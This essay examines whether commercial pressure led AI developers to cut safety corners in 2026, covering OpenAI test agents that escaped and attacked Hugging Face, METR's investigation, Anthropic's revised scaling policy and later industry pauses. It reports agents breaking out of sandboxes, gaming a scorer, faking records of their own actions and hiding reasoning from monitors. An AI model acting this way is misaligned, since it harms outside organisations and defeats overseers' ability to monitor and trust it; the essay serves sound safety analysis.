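The emails and the timeline are compatible because they concern different decisions. Executives could have knowingly accepted limited monitoring to keep a release date. Staff would then have had to piece together the danger from scattered alarms, and their warnings might not have reached the executives. In that case, the drift in June and July partly resulted from the earlier trade-off.

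Vaughan would probably caution against reading too much into the mention of a deadline. She describes a "culture of production" at NASA, in which schedules were so routine that managers who put them first thought they were just doing their jobs. An OpenAI executive might likewise have mentioned the deadline without weighing the danger. A reply in which the executive discussed the risk and then set it aside would be much stronger evidence of a trade-off than one that only mentioned the deadline.

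### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the attack, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

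About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but still took part.

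The test's impossible tasks were a weakness that someone might have caught earlier. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. That pattern was visible only afterwards, but a developer can check in advance whether a task has a known solution, or tell agents that they may give up.

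The investigators also found that about 7% of the agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, in what looked like small experiments. A monitor that relied only on this record could have been misled. One that also read the agents' reasoning might have caught the cheating, because the agents discussed it openly there and seemed to make no effort to disguise it.

The investigation adds much less about the people at OpenAI. Several researchers said the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This was a missed warning only if the researchers knew about it at the time, and they may have learned it from the company's review in August.

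OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, none of which covered what staff had known or why they let the tests continue. The events of May, the adequacy of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. The claim that OpenAI's leaders did not recognise the message board's significance therefore rests on the company's word.

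METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

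Other records may be harder for outsiders to get. Outside lawyers worked on OpenAI's response to the attack, and the security firm CrowdStrike assisted them as an expert. This arrangement is common after a break-in, but it may let OpenAI claim that some of CrowdStrike's findings are privileged, as Meta did with its lawyers' advice on research. The emails and the June messages could still become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

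### An investigator with legal powers

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, had much wider access in a comparable case. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its human operator was supposed to be watching the road but was looking at her phone.

The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, and it decides for itself what to ask. In its 2019 report on the crash, it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when they oversee an automated system. It attributed these failings to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few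 months before the crash.

Uber had also received a written warning. The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme, had emailed executives and lawyers days before the crash. He complained that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained.

An investigator with such powers could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff what they were thinking on 27 June and the leaders who approved the restart what they had heard. US law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have somewhat less reason to fear its conclusions. OpenAI had no such protection when it chose between the words "could" and "should".

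Even so, a finding of inadequate safety culture would not show whether the shortcuts were deliberate. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign legal blame. A poor safety culture can develop through years of drift, or because executives knowingly decided to spend money elsewhere. The interviews and documents that the NTSB publishes with its reports would probably be better evidence of which happened than the finding itself.

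### Escapes at other companies

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge, according to The New York Times. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's cases occurred in misconfigured tests dating back to April. METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, as The Decoder notes, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious.

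Models at these companies may have become better at finding security flaws faster than testers expected, so barriers that had contained earlier models stopped working at about the same time. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, which a careful company with no deadline could also have missed. Anthropic disclosed its cases only on 30 July, so OpenAI could not have learned from them in June.

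But surprise is a weaker excuse as warnings accumulate. In May, OpenAI's staff probably didn't know that agents would organise themselves like this. By 7 July, the company had evidence that agents in this same test had taken control of an internal service. In September, it disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review also found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed, and the company then paused training of its most advanced models. The newest model may have exceeded expectations again, but by then the company knew what kind of failure to expect.

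Somebody set up Anthropic's tests wrongly, so that case doesn't really count as a surprise about the models' abilities either. People make such mistakes more often when they are in a hurry, but they also make them when they have plenty of time.

Shared incentives may explain why the companies failed to notice the escapes. Tsoy's model suggests that a developer has weaker commercial reasons to prevent harm to strangers than to its customers, and the organisations the escaped agents attacked weren't necessarily customers. OpenAI's practice fits this pattern, because its products had protections that its internal tests lacked. When it later gave its agents the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold. A test of a model's full abilities has to leave out some protections, but OpenAI could still have used monitors.

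The missing monitors could also have an innocent explanation. Testers who believe a test environment is sealed will see little need to monitor it, and people at several companies could have made the same mistake. This explanation is less plausible for OpenAI, because the two employees had emailed executives about the subject months earlier. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Google, Meta or Anthropic sent a similar warning.

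Some companies may also have been more careful than others. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research nonprofit, told The New York Times that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which he thought had very bad security and sloppy training practices. He added that other companies were not much better. OpenAI has the most known incidents, about a dozen, but it has also reviewed millions of records of its models' behaviour since July. A company that searches less thoroughly will find fewer escapes, so the count is a poor measure of which company was most careless.

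The UK's AI Security Institute would make a better comparison, because it runs hacking tests on the same companies' models but is a government body with nothing to sell and no launch dates to meet. If agents escape from its tests about as often, and go unnoticed for as long, then commercial pressure can't be the main reason they escaped at OpenAI.

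## Anthropic's dropped pause pledge and the slowdowns of 2026

Anthropic is a good test of how far commercial pressure can change a company's safety practices, because its founders set out to resist that pressure. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026), seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021 over concerns that OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, becoming the first developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic promised in the policy to pause if safeguards fell behind, but removed that promise in February 2026.

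### The old and new wording

For each level of dangerous capability, the policy set safeguards that Anthropic had to put in place before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a later description of the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

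Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

An appendix to the policy lists the conditions under which Anthropic would still delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic kept the appendix when it revised the policy in July.

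Anthropic stopped promising stronger safeguards, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, and now only recommends them to the industry. Williams and Freund point out that it did not weaken any safeguard already in use. The change is hard to fit to the definition of a safety shortcut, because the company lowered its standard before it could fall short.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it paused while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

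Whether pausing alone backfires depends on how much more careful the company is than its rivals. Suppose two developers are equally likely to build a very powerful model first, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one builds it first and 30% if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 20%. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one will build it first, but it will be under less pressure and take more time, which lowers its risk to 25%. The pause still raises the overall risk by five percentage points.

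If the careful developer's own risk is 22%, the overall risk without a pause is 26%, so pausing helps slightly. In this example, a pause backfires only if the careful developer's own risk is below 20%. Anthropic believes it is much safer than its rivals, but the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C. The result also depends on how much the rival slows down, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a credible commitment to caution can slow rivals.

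Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, the company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models appear before such trials finish. Second, governments had not acted as the company had hoped. Third, some of the planned safeguards were more than any single firm could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

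### A broken promise or a better judgement

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also concerned at first. Pausing would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report admitting high risk while justifying a release would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

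One interpretation is that competition forced a company that cared about safety to drop its pause pledge. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic attributed the change partly to "heightened competition". The new conditions for delay also depend almost entirely on what rivals do.

But the pledge may never have been as firm as it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They say that many people still took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company got credit for a pledge that would require little of it until it had to pause.

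The pledge had some effect. To comply with it, Anthropic developed filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons and activated the corresponding set of safeguards in May 2025. So the policy could make the company spend money on safeguards it could afford, but nobody knows whether it could have made the company pause development.

The pledge may also have discouraged Anthropic from checking carefully whether its models had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund relay the company's argument that staff have a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so leads to a pause. This resembles the incentive for deliberate ignorance at Meta, except that Anthropic openly cited it as a reason to change the rule. Dropping the required pause may make Anthropic's reports more honest, but it also removes the protection the pause was supposed to provide.

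It is also plausible that Anthropic changed its judgement about pausing alone. It already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, so the collective problem was not new, but the lack of government action was partly new evidence. Drift is a poor explanation, because the company rewrote the policy deliberately and gave its reasons at length. The hardest question is whether its leaders changed their minds about the danger of pausing or just found the promise too burdensome. Their internal estimates of how much riskier the other developers were would help answer this.

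Williams and Freund eventually decided that admitting the limits of the pledge was better than leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They were glad that Anthropic would now publish regular risk reports covering some models it uses only internally. But they thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

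### The pauses of August

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, poor safeguards became a much greater legal and reputational risk for AI developers. OpenAI faced subpoenas and hostile publicity, and other developers had reason to fear the same. The following months were therefore something like a natural experiment. If incentives drive shortcuts, companies should take fewer of them when those risks rise.

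On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some training of its frontier models and moved resources to safety. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, the company began releasing another model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers.

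Anthropic had found its own models breaking into outside systems. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### September's words and deeds

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Employees also made their case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Coxon on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking agreements between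 countries.

Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was asking for less than some of his staff wanted.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need to slow down together, but also said that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. These positions are consistent if he thinks each company should decide for itself when to wait. In that case, he disagreed with Amodei more about whether companies could be trusted to delay on their own than about delay itself.

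On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

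The shelved release suggests that an unfavourable test could stop an OpenAI launch. When the company released GPT-4o in 2024, it was unclear whether any test result could have changed the launch date.

On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump had called the proposals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China, so the companies had little reason to expect him to insist on anything burdensome.

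### What has happened since October

OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company first had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed them and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

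The pause therefore led to real repairs, but outsiders can't tell whether 11 days were enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

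Anthropic's largest slowdown came later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, published on 30 November, describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training Anthropic's next model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the pre-training delay, and that he would extend it if the company's progress by January did not satisfy him.

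Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though it did not say in that report how serious they were. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* adds that the company had moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and planned to move over 100 more, or about 2% of its 5,300 employees.

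Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. The gap is unusually direct evidence that competition limits a company's caution, because he published both what he thought sensible and what his company would do alone. However, he had less reason to keep the recommended figure realistic, since Anthropic did not yet have to follow it.

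The cost of the shorter wait may be small. Suppose each new model lets the company do research 20% faster than the previous one. Waiting 14 days then costs

14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of research

At 60 to 90 days, the delay would be 12 to 18 days. Six weeks without pre-training could cause a longer delay than either, although staff can do other useful work in the meantime.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic has slowed overall. In November METR, which Anthropic had agreed to let assess its models and safety practices, found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei compared its pace to driving. He told CNBC that AI had made it possible to go 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and that Anthropic had chosen to go 90, which is still faster than before.

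### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most powerful models. She cited more than two dozen sources, who said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some wanted the companies to restrict such models to internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

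The sources said that a capable model can learn to bypass safeguards during reinforcement learning if cheating earns a higher score. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their written reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy human monitors. If this is accurate, monitoring has become harder since the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI's agents discussed their cheating openly.

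An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might delay its work despite the expense. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that Axios reported no response from executives to the more specific accusation that they would put profits first.

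The Axios article is good evidence that some employees are afraid, but it does not measure how dangerous the models are. It includes no test results, and its sources are anonymous. Even if two dozen of them worked at Anthropic, they would be less than 0.5% of its staff, and people who disagree with their employer are more likely to speak to a journalist. METR and Redwood found a way around OpenAI's monitors, which makes the account more plausible, but they tested OpenAI's systems rather than the models Axios described.

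### Is the caution a sales pitch?

Sceptics think such warnings serve the companies' interests. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) calls them "AI FUD", short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, and says in its headline that the insiders "want everyone leashed". According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears a distraction, though he said unsafe laboratories should shut down. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so Huang has a financial interest in dismissing the fears.

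One possible motive is a good reputation before a stock-market listing, because investors might pay more for a company that customers and governments trust. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two months after Amodei's first essay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and quotes his promise that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure."

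The later measures fit this motive less well. Five days after the listing, Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios about a pre-training delay, and Amodei gave the details the following week. Neither statement could have raised the price investors had already paid for their shares. The company's leaders still had reason to care about the share price, since each of the seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion. The shares had fallen below their offering price the week before the essay and rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the wait. Investors may have been reacting to the announcement or to something else.

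Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The warning is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, because companies have legal reasons to list dangers that might hurt shareholders.

The second possible motive is to burden competitors with rules. Common limits would bind Anthropic and OpenAI too, but they might make it harder for others to catch up. Anthropic has proposed a safety bill that, according to Tom's Hardware, applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage are at stake. That threshold is hard to reconcile with an attempt to burden small companies over minor faults. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also recommended sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But its closest rivals are large, so it could still benefit from rules that apply only to large developers.

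The third suggestion is that calling a model "too dangerous to release" advertises its power. Talk of danger may work as advertising, but withholding a product is a poor way to prove its quality. Suppose a company with a strong model would lose $10 billion in sales by withholding it, and one with a weak model would lose $2 billion. If investors added $5 billion to the value of any company they believed had a dangerously powerful model, only the company with the weak model would gain by withholding it. Investors who understood this would not treat withholding as evidence of a powerful model.

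Anthropic could advertise its models better with a difficult result that outsiders can check than by saying it struggled to control them. Axios reports, for example, that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem over 150 years old.

The marketing explanation is especially weak for employees. Anthropic's staff hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and warnings that lead to a shutdown or heavy regulation could destroy much of that wealth. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares vested, so he does not seem to have been trying to sell the product, though he could still be wrong.

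### Sacrifices and timing

Whatever the companies' motives, the delays and withheld releases disrupted their training or reduced what they could sell. OpenAI paused important training twice, first for two weeks and then for 11 days. It gave up, or at least postponed, the revenue from a planned product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's pause in general releases also reduces what it can sell.

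But a company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. It loses sales but does not fall behind its rivals, and may even gain an advantage over them because they have no access to the model. The 14-day wait is short, but it matters because it restricts this internal use, which competitors have most reason to fear. Amodei did not say in the reported announcement how outsiders could check that Anthropic was observing the wait.

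The essays, expressions of support and White House accord required much less sacrifice. Amodei's offer to give evaluators access led to published findings from METR, although investors may have welcomed the news that AI was speeding up the company's work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances can force a company to do the right thing.

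The timing partly supports the view that incentives drive shortcuts. Months before July, OpenAI executives had responded to a warning about monitoring by saying that tests had to go ahead quickly. After the attack became public, the company stopped training. But the same people may also have come to take the danger more seriously, because an escape that had seemed hypothetical had now happened. In the summer of 2026, the consequences of carelessness grew worse for developers just as the evidence of danger improved, so more caution would be expected whether they had knowingly accepted the risk or sincerely disagreed that it was serious.

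The September pause is slightly more informative. OpenAI restarted on 1 October and said the pause had lasted 11 days, so it apparently began on 20 September, the day of the incident. The press reported it only around 25 September. OpenAI therefore seems to have paused before outsiders could react to the new incident, although it was already under scrutiny and probably expected to disclose what had happened.

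Some of the progress began before the exposure in July. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of building a system that finds weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as outsiders competing for rewards. The comparison with outside testers began in April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. The work concerned a different danger from the one revealed in July, and exposure can't have been the original reason for it. However, the goal was not binding, and Anthropic graded its own work.

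Anthropic's conduct also changed between February and November, and the change is hard to attribute to one cause. In February it refused to promise that it would slow down alone, and in November it delayed a model without any such promise. By then OpenAI had twice paused its training, which may have made delay less risky for Anthropic's position. Anthropic's models had also become more capable, and its staff more openly worried. Its leaders changed their emphasis too. In February the company stressed that the risk depended on what every developer did, whereas Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) stressed that developers' own choices could change the risk.

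The stock-market listing may now push the other way. Legal experts told NPR that shareholders' demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. A trust created to protect Anthropic's mission can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders, acting together, can dissolve the trust if a majority of voting shareholders agrees. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to spend a couple of months on extra tests.

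Anthropic will face an early example of such a decision in January. It must choose whether to start pre-training its delayed model, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the 15th, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). OpenAI resumed training before Anthropic's delay began, so Anthropic will be deciding whether to keep waiting while a close rival continues to train.
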